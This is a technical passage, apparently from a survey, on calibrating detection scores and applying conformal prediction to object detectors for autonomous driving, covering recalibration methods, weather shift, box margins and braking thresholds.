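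$$\widehat{\text{CE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar z_i - s_i\bigr|, \qquad \bar z_i = \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} k_{ij}\, z_j}{\sum_{j\neq i} k_{ij}}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is a weighted average of how correct the other boxes were, with the most weight on boxes whose scores are close to that of box $i$. The estimator is consistent, so it approaches the true calibration error as the number of boxes grows, whereas binned estimates often don't. It is also differentiable, so a network can train on it directly. The user still has to choose how quickly the kernel shrinks, which affects the result much as bin width does. The user also has to choose $\psi$, which raises the same problem as choosing an IoU limit.

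### Recalibrating a trained detector

Interest in correcting the scores of neural networks grew after Guo and colleagues (2017) found that modern networks tended to be overconfident. Lane counts about ten new calibration metrics a year since then, although calibration research began about 75 years ago. Lane also cites a proof that logistic regression, a very simple classifier, can be inherently overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

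The usual correction is post-hoc, meaning that engineers leave the trained network unchanged and fit a function that converts its scores. To fit it, they need labelled images that the network did not train on. A detector usually performs better on its training images than on new ones, so a function fitted to the training images would leave the scores on new images too high. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) warns that a detector calibrated on its training data should not count as well calibrated.

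Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised, has one parameter, the temperature $T$. It divides the logits, from which the network computes its probabilities, by $T$. For a detector with a separate score $p$ for each class, the new score is $\sigma(\sigma^{-1}(p)/T)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds. Engineers pick the $T$ that makes the held-out labels most probable. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.33. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for every $T$, so temperature scaling can't correct a detector that is overconfident over the whole range.

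Platt scaling adds a shift. In the form that Kuzucu and colleagues use,

$$p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + b\bigr), \quad a \geq 0$$

Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -\log 10$ divides the odds by ten at every score, which temperature scaling cannot do. This would correct the scores of a DETR model that reached the theoretical optimum of its weighted loss. In practice, engineers fit $a$ and $b$ to the held-out boxes.

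Isotonic regression assumes only that the correction never reverses the order of two scores. It chooses the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the held-out boxes. Suppose a detector has 100 boxes at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, of which 50, 66 and 60 are correct. The fraction of correct boxes falls from 0.66 to 0.60 between the last two scores, so the method averages them, and the new scores are 0.50, 0.63 and 0.63.

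Because isotonic regression is flexible, it can overfit a small sample. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) considers Platt scaling, which has only two parameters, the better choice when data are scarce. Isotonic regression also merges scores, which creates ties between boxes that the detector had ranked. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that these ties can disturb rankings, whereas a strictly increasing function such as Platt scaling preserves them.

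The target of the fit depends on which error engineers want to reduce. For D-ECE, they label each held-out box 1 if it is a correct detection and 0 if it is not. For LaECE₀, they use the box's IoU, so the corrected score predicts overlap. Kuzucu and colleagues fit a separate function for each class and leave out very low-scoring boxes, which would otherwise dominate the fit.

None of these functions can move a box or recover a missed pedestrian. They also assign the same calibrated score to any two boxes with the same class and original score, even if one contains a sharp object and the other a blurred one at the edge of the image.

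### Using the box to correct its score

Küppers and colleagues addressed part of this limitation by making the correction depend on the box's position and size. Their simplest version is a logistic regression with six parameters and five inputs: the logit of the score, the two coordinates of the box's centre, its width and its height. A box at the edge of the image can then receive a larger reduction than one in the middle with the same score.

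The simple version can only increase or decrease the log-odds steadily from left to right, so it cannot lower the scores at both edges relative to the middle. The version based on beta distributions can, and has 11 parameters. Another version models the five inputs with two multivariate normal distributions, one for correct boxes and one for incorrect boxes. It can represent correlations, such as between a box's vertical position and its size, but it has 61 parameters and therefore needs more data.

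Unlike the score-only methods, a box-dependent correction can change the order of boxes within a class. Küppers and colleagues report that their methods outperformed standard recalibration for detection, though they partly devised the measure that shows the improvement. The correction also depends on how the camera is mounted. At a different angle, "near the left edge" refers to another part of the road, and engineers would have to fit the correction again.

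### Calibration losses in training

Another approach adds a term for miscalibration to the training loss, so that all the network's parameters can adapt. This may change the predicted boxes and their ranking. The method needs no held-out set to fit a correction, but engineers have to retrain the detector, and improving calibration may reduce accuracy.

The loss of Pathiraja and colleagues has two terms, both computed from several dropout passes through the network. The first term combines the average confidence for each class with the agreement between passes, and compares the result with how often that class occurs in the batch. The second compares each box's IoU with how consistent its coordinates are across passes. Because the class term compares averages over a whole batch, errors from overconfident and underconfident boxes can cancel out.

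*Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) presents a simpler loss, BPC, that pushes the scores of accurate predictions up and those of inaccurate ones down. Popordanoska and colleagues object that none of these earlier losses is a consistent estimate of calibration error, and add their own density-based estimate to the training loss instead. They report that this lowers calibration error for several detectors while keeping accuracy similar, and that fine-tuning an already trained detector is enough.

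All three papers report better calibration than their baselines. In the papers by Popordanoska and colleagues and Pathiraja and colleagues, the post-hoc correction method is temperature scaling, which is the weakest of the methods described above.

### Were simple methods undervalued?

Kuzucu and colleagues argued that the comparisons had been unfair to post-hoc methods, for reasons that they tested one at a time.

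The choice of calibration images made the largest difference. Earlier papers had fitted the correction for COCO detectors on images from a different collection, Objects365. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, once on Objects365 images and once on held-out COCO images. The uncorrected detector had a D-ECE of 0.128 on COCO. Fitting on Objects365 raised this to 0.142, while fitting on COCO lowered it to 0.013.

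The detectors used as baselines were also undertrained. On Cityscapes, earlier work had trained Deformable DETR for as many passes as on COCO, although Cityscapes has about a fortieth as many training images. Training it for four times as many passes and on larger images lowered its D-ECE from 0.138 to 0.029 without any calibration method. The D-ECE of Cal-DETR, the leading detector with calibration built into its training, also fell, from 0.084 to 0.040, but was no longer lower than Deformable DETR's.

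The main comparison used a random split of the COCO validation images, with one part for fitting and the other for testing. The detectors with training losses came from their original public releases. The table gives results for boxes that score above 0.30, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, uncorrected | 0.128 | 0.132 |
| BPC (training loss) | 0.098 | 0.131 |
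| Cal-DETR (training loss) | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| Platt scaling fitted for D-ECE | 0.009 | 0.163 |
| Platt scaling fitted for LaECE | 0.110 | 0.115 |
| Isotonic regression fitted for D-ECE | 0.013 | 0.157 |
| Isotonic regression fitted for LaECE | 0.102 | 0.089 |

Platt scaling reduced D-ECE to about a tenth of Cal-DETR's value, but it made LaECE worse than with no correction. This is the same conflict as in the example with precision 0.9 and IoU 0.75. An engineer who asks for a "calibrated detector" therefore has to specify which event the scores should match.

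Isotonic regression also worked on 14 detectors of different designs, including two that match images to text. Their LaECE₀ ranged from 0.106 to 0.344 before correction and from 0.067 to 0.089 after it, with almost no change in detection accuracy. The mean absolute difference between each box's score and its own IoU, a stricter measure, improved much less. For Deformable DETR, it fell only from 0.271 to 0.231. This is expected because a function of the score alone cannot separate two boxes that both score 0.7 but have IoUs of 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are right on average, but each is off by 0.2.

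The case for simple methods is strong but qualified. The post-hoc methods used extra labelled images from the same source as the test images, and a team may not have such images for the streets where its cars will drive. Two of the four authors also helped devise LaECE, although the post-hoc methods keep their advantage on the older D-ECE. Most of the evidence against training losses comes from one family of detectors, because the losses were available for Deformable DETR.

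*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts this result and argues that training losses are worthwhile only if they fix something rescaling can't. Its example is detecting tiny people in infrared drone images. Shifting a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall by 4 pixels sideways leaves an IoU of 0.82, but the same shift leaves 0.33 for a box 8 pixels wide and 20 tall. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the smaller detection is labeled wrong even though it is only 4 pixels off, and the model trains on that bad label. The paper replaces IoU in the training target with a measure that depends less on size.

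### When the images differ from the calibration set

A post-hoc correction is fitted to how often the detector was right on the calibration images, so it may fail on other images. Oksuz and colleagues tested this by fitting corrections on one dataset and applying them to another. For everyday objects, they fitted on COCO and tested on Objects365. Linear regression lowered the LaECE of Faster R-CNN from 0.433 to 0.177, raised that of ATSS from 0.157 to 0.168, and hardly changed that of Deformable DETR.

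Kuzucu and colleagues saw the same with Deformable DETR, whose LaECE₀ on Objects365 images rose slightly, from 0.164 to 0.172, after isotonic regression. The results suggest that a correction carries over to other images when it removes a large overconfidence that the detector has on all of them. Fine adjustments fitted to one set of images may worsen calibration on another.

### Rain, fog and night

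Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured calibration on images of real bad weather. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes. They tested the detectors, without correcting their scores, on 3,563 clear images from BDD100K and on images from a second collection, ACDC: 490 in fog, 1,661 in rain, 487 at night and 496 in snow. The table shows the ECE at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

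| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (one-stage, small) | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| YOLOv8m (one-stage, medium) | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| YOLO11m (one-stage, medium) | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.256 | 0.237 |
| DETR (transformer) | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.579 | 0.539 |

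The preprint's results suggest that the YOLO detectors stay well calibrated in all weathers, Faster R-CNN gets moderately worse, and DETR is badly calibrated even on a clear day, but its design doesn't support a firm conclusion.

Mahin and colleagues don't state a score threshold or the number of bins. If the YOLO results include many boxes with scores near 0, the low calibration errors may come from the same dilution that Oksuz and colleagues produced with dummy boxes. YOLO's calibration errors even fall at night, when its detection accuracy drops by more than half. Its smallest version finds 45 percent of the people in the clear images and 25 percent at night, but the ECE excludes the people it misses.

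The DETR result may reflect poor training. Its mAP on clear images was 0.28, compared with 0.68 for YOLO11m, and all five detectors used the same learning rate and number of passes. On Cityscapes, longer training on larger images had greatly improved the calibration of Deformable DETR. Each detector was also trained only once, so the differences between the YOLO versions could be due to chance.

Finally, the bad-weather images come from ACDC and the clear ones do not, so different cameras, streets or labelling may explain part of the increase in calibration error for Faster R-CNN and DETR. The ranking of the detector types is therefore weak evidence. The finding that both detectors were more poorly calibrated in all four bad conditions than on clear images is somewhat firmer, because it compares each detector with itself.

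An older experiment isolates the effect of fog more cleanly. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted corrections on images without fog, then tested them on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to Cityscapes images. With isotonic regression, the LaECE₀ of Deformable DETR was 0.090 on the ordinary test images and 0.100 in fog, compared with 0.203 and 0.185 without correction. Cal-DETR did no better in fog than the uncorrected detector, with an error of 0.200. Isotonic regression was less effective on images with a mixture of artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, where the error rose to 0.164, still below the uncorrected 0.214.

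However, the fog made detection worse. The corrected detector's LRP error rose from 56.8 to 69.5 percent, although its calibration error barely changed. Checking only the calibration of the boxes would miss most of this loss, so a test in bad weather should report recall at the same operating threshold.

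## Prediction sets with a chosen error rate

With conformal prediction, an engineer chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method returns as many answers as it needs to stay within that rate. For a blurred speed-limit sign, the result might be "60 or 80". Recalibration only changes the score of a single answer. Boursinos and Koutsoukos see a practical advantage in prediction sets over temperature and Platt scaling, because a set with two labels is an obvious reason for a car to take another picture, whereas it is unclear at what rescaled probability it should do so.

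### From a nonconformity score to a set

The usual version for neural networks is inductive, or split, conformal prediction. Engineers divide their labelled data into a training set and a calibration set, and train the network only on the training set. They also choose a nonconformity score $\alpha(x, y)$, which measures how badly the label $y$ fits the input $x$, given the training examples. One simple score is the number of images with a label other than $y$ among the $k$ training images most similar to $x$.

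They then compute this score for each of the $n$ calibration examples with its true label, which gives $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$. When a new image $x$ arrives, the program tries every possible label $j$ and computes a p-value:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i \geq \alpha(x, j)\}| + 1}{n + 1}$$

The prediction set $\Gamma^{\epsilon}$ contains every label whose p-value is above the chosen error rate $\epsilon$.

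Suppose a car photographs a speed-limit sign, and the program uses 1,000 calibration scores and 10 neighbours, the training images most similar to the photo. Eight neighbours show "60" and two show "80".

| Label | Nonconformity | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 2 | 39 | 40/1,001 ≈ 0.04 |
| "80" | 8 | 9 | 10/1,001 ≈ 0.01 |
| Any other | 10 | 3 | 4/1,001 ≈ 0.004 |

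At an error rate of 0.017, the prediction set contains only "60". At a stricter rate of 0.005 it contains both "60" and "80", and at 0.05 it is empty.

The p-value of 0.04 means that about 4 percent of the calibration signs fitted their own true label at least as badly as this sign fits "60". It is not the probability that the sign's true label is "60", and the p-values of all the labels need not add up to 1. The only probability a planner could use is the error rate of the whole procedure.

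Real signs give similar results. In their longer study, Boursinos and Koutsoukos computed prediction sets for a picture of a 60 km/h sign. The set was "50, 60 or 80" at error rates from 0.001 to 0.004, "50 or 60" up to 0.006, and "60" alone up to 0.0124.

### Why the error rate holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that one could reorder the calibration and test examples without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If it holds, the new example's score under its true label is one more member of a group of $n + 1$ scores, and is equally likely to have any rank in the group. The set omits the true label only if this score is among the highest fraction $\epsilon$ of the group, so

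$$P(y \notin \Gamma^{\epsilon}) \leq \epsilon.$$

Ties between scores can only make errors rarer. The argument does not depend on the network's accuracy or the choice of nonconformity score. A poor score produces large sets, but they still miss the true label no more often than the chosen error rate.

The p-value adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator to count the new example as a member of the group. Boursinos and Koutsoukos omit these ones in the traffic-sign paper and divide the count by $n$. A label that fits worse than every calibration example then has a p-value of 0, so the prediction set excludes it at any error rate. With 50 calibration scores and an error rate of 0.01, the set would exclude the true label whenever its score was the highest of the 51. This happens about 2 percent of the time, which is twice the chosen rate. With several thousand scores, the difference is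 negligible.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and a chosen rate of 5 percent, the true error rate for a given calibration set typically differs from 5 percent by about 0.7 percentage points.

### What an empty set means

At an error rate of 0.05, the program returns no label for the sign, because even "60" fits worse than the limit allows. An empty set always counts as an error because it lacks the true label. It may indicate an input unlike the training data, such as a sign half covered by snow. Sets with several labels instead suggest that the chosen error rate is too low for the network's accuracy. Boursinos and Koutsoukos therefore designed their monitor with separate outputs for the two cases.

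An empty set can also appear because the engineer allowed more errors than the network makes. In one configuration from the longer study by Boursinos and Koutsoukos, at an allowed error rate of 0.3 percent, no set had more than one label and 0.3 percent of the sets were wrong. Raising the allowed rate to 2 percent gained nothing and increased errors to 2.1 percent. Sets can only shrink as the allowed rate rises, so all the additional errors were correct single answers that had become empty sets.

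### Learning which images are similar

Counting neighbours works only if similar images have the same label. Raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity, because two different signs in shade may have closer pixel values than the same sign in sun and in shade. Comparing raw pixels also takes a lot of computation, because an image of 96 by 96 pixels in three colours has 27,648 values.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, compared images by the values in the next-to-last layer of an ordinary classifier. In later papers they trained a triplet network to produce distances directly. It consists of three copies of one network with the same parameters. One copy processes an anchor image $x$, another an image $x^+$ of the same class, and the third an image $x^-$ of a different class. Each copy turns its image into a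 short list of numbers, 128 of them for traffic signs. If $d$ is the distance between two such lists and $m$ is a fixed margin, the training loss is

$$L = \max\bigl(d(x, x^+) - d(x, x^-) + m,\ 0\bigr)$$

For example, if the same-class image is at distance 0.4 from the anchor, the image from another class is at 0.6 and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to 0 once the image from the other class is at least 0.9 away. Most randomly chosen triplets soon have a loss of 0 and no longer change the network. Training therefore pairs each anchor with the most distant image of its own class and with images of other classes that are closer to the anchor than that image.

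With such distances, the program can also use a nonconformity score that needs less memory. It averages the training images of each class into a centroid, which is the only point it has to store for that class. The score is the distance to the candidate label's centroid divided by the distance to the nearest other centroid.

The longer study tested these scores on 26,640 traffic-sign images in 43 classes, on recordings of five speakers, and on a wall-following robot. The table gives the lowest error rate at which no calibration example had more than one label in its set, so lower is better. A Siamese network learns distances from pairs of images instead of triplets.

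| Basis for comparing inputs | Signs, neighbours | Signs, centroids | Robot, neighbours | Robot, centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.198 | 0.428 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.011 | 0.182 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Triplet network | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Siamese network | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.062 |

Learned features are clearly better than raw input. They also speed up the search for a sign's neighbours, which took 0.6 milliseconds with the triplet network and 654 with raw pixels. The case for learning distances is weaker. Both distance networks improved the centroid score, but the ordinary classifier did best on traffic signs when the score used neighbours.

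The raw-pixel results also show that prediction sets can meet the chosen error rate and still be of little use. With centroids and a chosen rate of 1 percent, only 0.9 percent of the sets omitted the true sign, but every set contained more than one label.

### A robot that follows a wall

*Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses 5,456 recorded readings from a robot that drives anticlockwise around a room, close to the walls. Nine times a second, the robot reads 24 ultrasound sensors and chooses between going straight, a slight left turn, a slight right turn and a sharp right turn. A triplet network with a neighbour vote chose the recorded action for 91.2 percent of the test readings, compared with 88.5 percent for an ordinary classifier.

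With centroids and a target error rate of 9.2 percent, the monitor returned single actions, and 8.8 percent of its sets were wrong. At nine readings a second, this would be about 0.8 errors per second. With a target of 1 percent, errors fell to 0.9 percent, but half of the sets contained more than one action. An engineer can therefore choose the error rate freely only if the robot has a safe response to sets with more than one action, because requiring single actions means accepting the network's error rate.

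With the neighbour score and an error rate of 1 percent, every set contained several actions and included the correct one. This is probably because the score takes only whole numbers up to $k$. If more than 1 percent of the calibration examples have the highest possible score, every label has a p-value above 0.01, so the program never excludes a label.

### Asking the camera for another frame

A car approaching a sign can take more pictures before it decides. Boursinos and Koutsoukos designed a loop that computes a prediction set for each frame and accepts a label only after $k$ consecutive frames have produced sets containing only that label. If a frame produces an empty set or several labels, the count starts again.

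They tested the triplet network on separate frames and on whole sequences of 30 frames showing a car's approach to one sign. With the chosen error rate at 1.7 percent, the prediction sets were wrong for 1.7 percent of the separate frames and 5.6 percent of the frames in sequences. No set in either test had more than one label.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos attribute the difference to dependence between frames. Each frame resembles the one before it, so the limit on the error rate is no longer guaranteed. They also found that errors were most common in the early frames, where the sign is far away and covers few pixels.

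These explanations don't fully account for an error rate more than three times as high. Dependence makes errors cluster on certain signs but doesn't by itself raise the average error rate over many signs. Distant signs would raise it only if they were more common in the sequences than among the separate frames, but a random sample of frames should contain them in about the same proportion.

How the researchers split the data is a more likely cause. They set aside a tenth of the sequences for one test and a random tenth of the individual frames for the other, then shuffled the remaining frames and divided them between training and calibration. They don't state whether frames of the same sign ended up on both sides of the split, but the companion studies' count of 26,640 images suggests that they did, because it equals exactly 888 sequences of 30. If the individual frames came from such sequences,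 almost every frame in the second test had near-copies in the training set.

The calibration frames would also have had near-copies in the training data, so their nonconformity scores would have been lower than those of signs the network had never seen. The true label of a new sign would then score too high and be left out of the prediction set too often. On this reading, 1.7 percent is the error rate for familiar signs, and 5.6 percent is closer to the rate a car would have on a new road. The test of sequences is small, though, so a few difficult signs could have shifted its result. The robot studies have a similar weakness, since they also selected test readings at random from a continuous recording.

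Engineers can restore exchangeability by treating each sign as one example. They would keep all its frames on the same side of the split and use the highest nonconformity score in the sequence as the sign's score. The guarantee would then apply to all the frames at once, and the same approach works for whole trajectories. However, this leaves far fewer calibration examples. At an error rate of 1 percent, the method cannot exclude any label with fewer than 99 calibration signs, because the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$.

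The loop reduced errors, and for most settings the error rate fell as $k$ increased, but decisions took more frames. At chosen rates below 0.3 percent, the program never reached a decision. Each frame took about 1 millisecond to process, so computing time was not the obstacle. The loop has no guarantee of its own, because agreement between frames is weak evidence when they share a cause of error. A sticker that makes a "60" look like an "80" will probably do so in ten frames in a row.

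### Margins around boxes

The traffic-sign network that Ruchkin and colleagues cite for object detection only classifies images that show a sign. A detector must also locate objects, so a conformal method for detection must cover the bounding box as well as the label.

In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) used images taken from a train driver's position and enlarged the height and width of predicted boxes so that they would contain the signal with a chosen probability. In a simple version of this idea, the nonconformity score is the largest number of pixels by which the predicted box falls short of the true one on any side. With 99 calibration boxes and an error rate of 10 percent, engineers would use the 90th smallest score as the margin added on each side. If that margin is 7 pixels, a pedestrian box 40 pixels wide and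 100 tall becomes 54 by 114, and its area grows by 54 percent.

Taking the largest shortfall among the four sides makes the chosen error rate apply to the whole box. If engineers calibrated each side separately at a 10 percent error rate, up to 40 percent of the boxes could fail on at least one side.

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) distinguishes between containing the whole box and containing a chosen share of its pixels. For the pixel version, the loss $\ell_\lambda$ is the share of the true box that remains uncovered with margin $\lambda$. Conformal risk control chooses the smallest margin that satisfies

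$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\lambda(x_i, y_i) + 1\right) \leq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is now the permitted average loss. With 99 boxes and a limit of 10 percent, the uncovered shares may add up to at most 9. The whole-box version follows from the same formula if the loss is 1 whenever any part of the object sticks out.

The pixel version needs smaller margins, but its guarantee is harder to interpret in terms of safety. An average loss of 10 percent may mean that every box leaves a tenth of its pedestrian uncovered, which hardly matters to a planner, or that one box in ten misses its pedestrian entirely while the others cover theirs completely.

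A fixed margin is also unsuitable when objects differ greatly in size. Adding seven pixels on each side makes little difference to the box around a bus that fills half the image, but it makes a distant pedestrian's box of 8 by 20 pixels almost five times as large in area. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends fixed margins only where objects are similar in size, and otherwise margins that adapt to each object, for example by using an ensemble.

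The right margin may also depend on the object's class, which the detector may get wrong. The paper's method therefore first computes a conformal set of labels and then uses that set to compute intervals for the box. If the set is "pedestrian or cyclist", a cautious system can use the wider of the two margins. The total error rate is at most the sum of the rates for the two steps, so 1 percent for the label and 10 percent for the box give at most 11 percent. On three datasets, only the variants with a properly calibrated label set, or with all labels in the set, consistently reached the target for both labels and boxes. A variant without such a set still reached the target for boxes but missed it for labels.

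### When there is no box to enlarge

If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to enlarge. Calibrating margins on pairs of predicted and true boxes therefore gives a guarantee only for objects that the detector finds. If it finds 80 percent of pedestrians and the enlarged boxes contain 90 percent of those, the planner receives boxes that contain only 72 percent of all pedestrians. The label set in a two-step method has the same limitation, because it also belongs to a detected box.

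The pairing rule narrows the guarantee further. If engineers pair a predicted box with a true box only when their IoU exceeds 0.5, the worst-placed boxes never enter the calibration set. The engineers could instead count every missed object as a failure, but then a detector that misses 20 percent of the objects cannot reach a 10 percent error rate, whatever margin they add.

### Calibrating the decision instead of the prediction

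A planner needs to know which actions are safe, and it can be wasteful to get there by first covering the true position of every object. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, calibrate the set of actions directly. Let $A(X, Y)$ be the actions that are really safe given the observed situation $X$ and the unknown outcome $Y$. The method constructs a set $D(X)$ such that

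$$P\bigl(D(X) \subseteq A(X, Y)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

It starts from a family of candidate sets $D(X; \lambda)$ that shrink as $\lambda$ increases. For a car, these could be all the paths that pass at least $\lambda$ metres from a pedestrian's predicted position. For each calibration case, the score is the smallest $\lambda$ at which every remaining path was in fact safe:

$$V_i = \inf\{\lambda : D(X_i; \lambda) \subseteq A(X_i, Y_i)\}$$

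The system then adds one infinite score to the list and uses the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the result. The infinite score serves the same purpose as the 1s added in the p-value. Under exchangeability, the guarantee holds, and if no two scores are equal, the coverage probability exceeds $1 - \alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$.

If the pedestrian stops two metres further from the road than predicted, a set of positions has to extend two metres in that direction to contain her. But the score $V_i$ can stay low, because her position made no path more dangerous than predicted. The usual method first builds a set that covers the outcome, then excludes every action that would be unsafe for any outcome in the set. Bao and colleagues prove that, with the same family of sets, their method never permits fewer actions than the usual one.

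They also applied the method to detection, using 3,205 COCO images and the small detector YOLO11n. The "action" is how many boxes to keep from a list of up to 100, sorted by confidence. A list is safe for an object if at least one kept box has the right class and covers at least 60 percent of the object's true box. The target was for lists to be safe for 90 percent of all people, vehicles and traffic-related objects above a minimum size. The table shows averages over 100 random splits. The older conformal method in the comparison corrects for the largest error over all possible lists, including errors that don't affect safety.

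| Rule for keeping boxes | Objects covered | Mean boxes kept | Median boxes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe feasible set, same rule for all images | 90.0% | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Safe feasible set, adjusted to each image | 90.0% | 17.3 | 3.3 |
| Older conformal method, same rule for all images | 95.2% | 82.8 | 100 |
| Older conformal method, adjusted to each image | 95.1% | 50.1 | 41.0 |
| Score above 0.05 | 88.8% | 10.3 | 5 |
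| Score above 0.20 | 78.9% | 4.4 | 3 |

When the same rule applies to all images, the method amounts to choosing an operating threshold from data. That threshold has to be very low. At 0.20, already below the 0.30 common in calibration studies, the detector left about a fifth of the objects without an adequate box. A fixed threshold of 0.05 covered 89.9 percent of the objects when half of each object had to be covered, but only 86.5 percent when the requirement was 70 percent. The calibrated rule stayed at the 90 percent target in both cases by adjusting how many boxes it kept.

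Unlike the guarantee for box margins, this one accounts for missed objects. An object with no adequate box even in the full list gets an infinite score and counts against the permitted 10 percent. If such objects made up more than 10 percent, the quantile would be infinite and even the full list would miss the target. Here they made up at most 4.8 percent, since the older method covered 95.2 percent.

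The guarantee does not limit false boxes, so a planner would have to handle many empty ones. Covering 60 percent of an object is also easier than reaching an IoU of 0.6, because an oversized box meets the coverage requirement. The objects are not strictly exchangeable either, because those in the same photograph share its lighting and crowding. Bao and colleagues kept all objects from one photograph in the same part of each split, and the results matched the target.

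### An average can hide a bad class or scene

Like calibration, all these guarantees are averages, so they can hold overall and still fail for one class or scene. Suppose a method covers 90 percent of 1,000 road users, of which 900 are cars and 100 are cyclists. It could cover 846 cars, or 94 percent, but only 54 cyclists. The guarantee would still hold, although the method fails for nearly half of the cyclists.

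Methods designed to produce small sets may even make this worse. The image-adjusted version by Bao and colleagues learns its adjustment from training images, first covering every object and then excluding the roughly 10 percent that would require the most additional boxes. This roughly halves the median number of boxes, but the excluded objects are the ones the detector scores lowest, which on a road could include a pedestrian who is far away or partly hidden. Overall coverage after calibration is still 90 percent, so the average doesn't show this change.

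A conditional guarantee would keep the error rate within the chosen limit for each group. Engineers can get one for a few known groups by calibrating each separately, for example by setting a different box margin for each class. For an error rate of 1 percent, each group then needs at least 99 examples of its own. With exactly 99, the margin equals the largest shortfall among them, so a single odd example can determine it. Three classes in four kinds of weather would need at least 1,188 examples, including 99 of the rarest combination. Bao and colleagues leave conditional guarantees for their safe sets to future work.

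## From a detection score to braking or driving on

Whether a planner should brake for a low-scoring detection depends on the probability that somebody is there and on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian is in the car's path. Braking for nobody costs $C_{\text{false}}$, driving on when somebody is there costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, and a correct decision costs nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is cheaper when

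$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the probability threshold for braking is 0.01. If a false stop counts as a loss of 1 and the probability that a person is present is 0.02, the expected loss is 0.98 for braking and 1.98 for driving on. For detections right at the threshold, 99 out of 100 stops would be false.

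Any fixed threshold on calibrated scores implies how much worse a missed pedestrian is than a false stop. At a threshold of 0.5, the two count as equally bad. One common way to tune a detector is to maximise the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calculated in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that, for their detector, this amounts to accepting about 1.8 false alarms to avoid one miss. Maximising the F2 score, which favours recall, raises the figure only to 6.2.

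The threshold also depends on what the car can still do. Suppose that slowing gently while the pedestrian is far away is a tenth as bad as a hard stop and is enough to avoid the collision. The threshold for slowing is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 99), or about 0.001. A car should therefore react to weaker evidence when the pedestrian is far away than when the pedestrian is close, where only a hard stop would help and a vehicle behind might hit the car.

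### How wrong scores affect the decision

Suppose the car brakes when the detection score is above 0.01. If an overconfident detector gives a score of 0.02 when the true probability is 0.002, the car brakes, with an expected loss of 0.998, although driving on would have had an expected loss of 0.198. If an underconfident detector gives 0.005 when the true probability is 0.05, the car drives on, with an expected loss of 4.95 instead of the 0.95 from braking. The second mistake adds five times as much to the expected loss as the first. A score of 0.95 for a true probability of 0.8 adds nothing, because the car brakes either way.

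An error in a score changes this rule's decision only if it moves the score across the threshold, and such errors barely affect the usual calibration measures. In the underconfident example, the gap is only 0.045. Many calibration studies also discard boxes that score below 0.30, so their good results don't show whether scores near 0.01 are well calibrated.

Engineers who know how the scores are distorted can recalibrate them or move the threshold. At the theoretical optimum of its weighted loss, a DETR model's odds are ten times too high, so a true probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of 0.092.

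To decide whether to brake, the planner needs the probability that a person will be in the car's path, which depends on the motion forecast as well as the detection. A calibrated detection score gives only the probability that the detection is correct, which can be high even for someone standing safely on the pavement.

### Thresholds for fog and night

Taylor and colleagues studied how to set the confidence threshold of the detector YOLOv8x in bad weather without retraining it. They first used conformal risk control to choose a separate threshold for each weather condition. The loss for an image was the share of its objects with no matching box above the threshold, and they set the limit on the average loss at 20 percent.

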